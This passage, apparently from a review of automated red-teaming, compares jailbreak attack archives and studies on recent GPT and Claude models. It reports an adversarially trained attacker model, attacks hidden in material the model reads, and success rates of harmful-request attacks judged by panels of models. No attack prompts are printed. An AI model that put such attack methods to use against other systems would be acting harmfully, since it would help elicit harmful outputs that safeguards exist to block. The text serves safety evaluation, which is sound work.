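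Other developers may use archives without publishing the results, and some use different methods. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained by having it compete against the models it was testing. Its attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones. The attacker also outperformed human red teamers on an existing benchmark of attacks hidden in material the model reads. According to the paper, people may still find scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses.

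Published archives lag behind the newest models. In January 2026, Mitra ran experiments on GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which were already old by then. Qiao and colleagues tested more recent models (GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6), as did Munshi and colleagues (GPT-5-Mini).

Studies without such archives have tested later models. Jung and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 in scenarios for tool-using agents. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tried 7,826 harmful requests on Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. The strongest family of attacks succeeded on 5.0% of requests to Fable 5, 8.5% to Opus 4.8 and 8.8% to Fable 5.1. These rates can't be compared directly with EvoFlint's, because the requests, search budgets and judges differed.

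The published archives are at least one release behind the current models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Replaying them on the newer models would not replace a new search. Attacks transfer worst from less safe models to safer ones, so if the newer models are safer, the old attacks would probably have a low success rate even if a new search could still find many failures.
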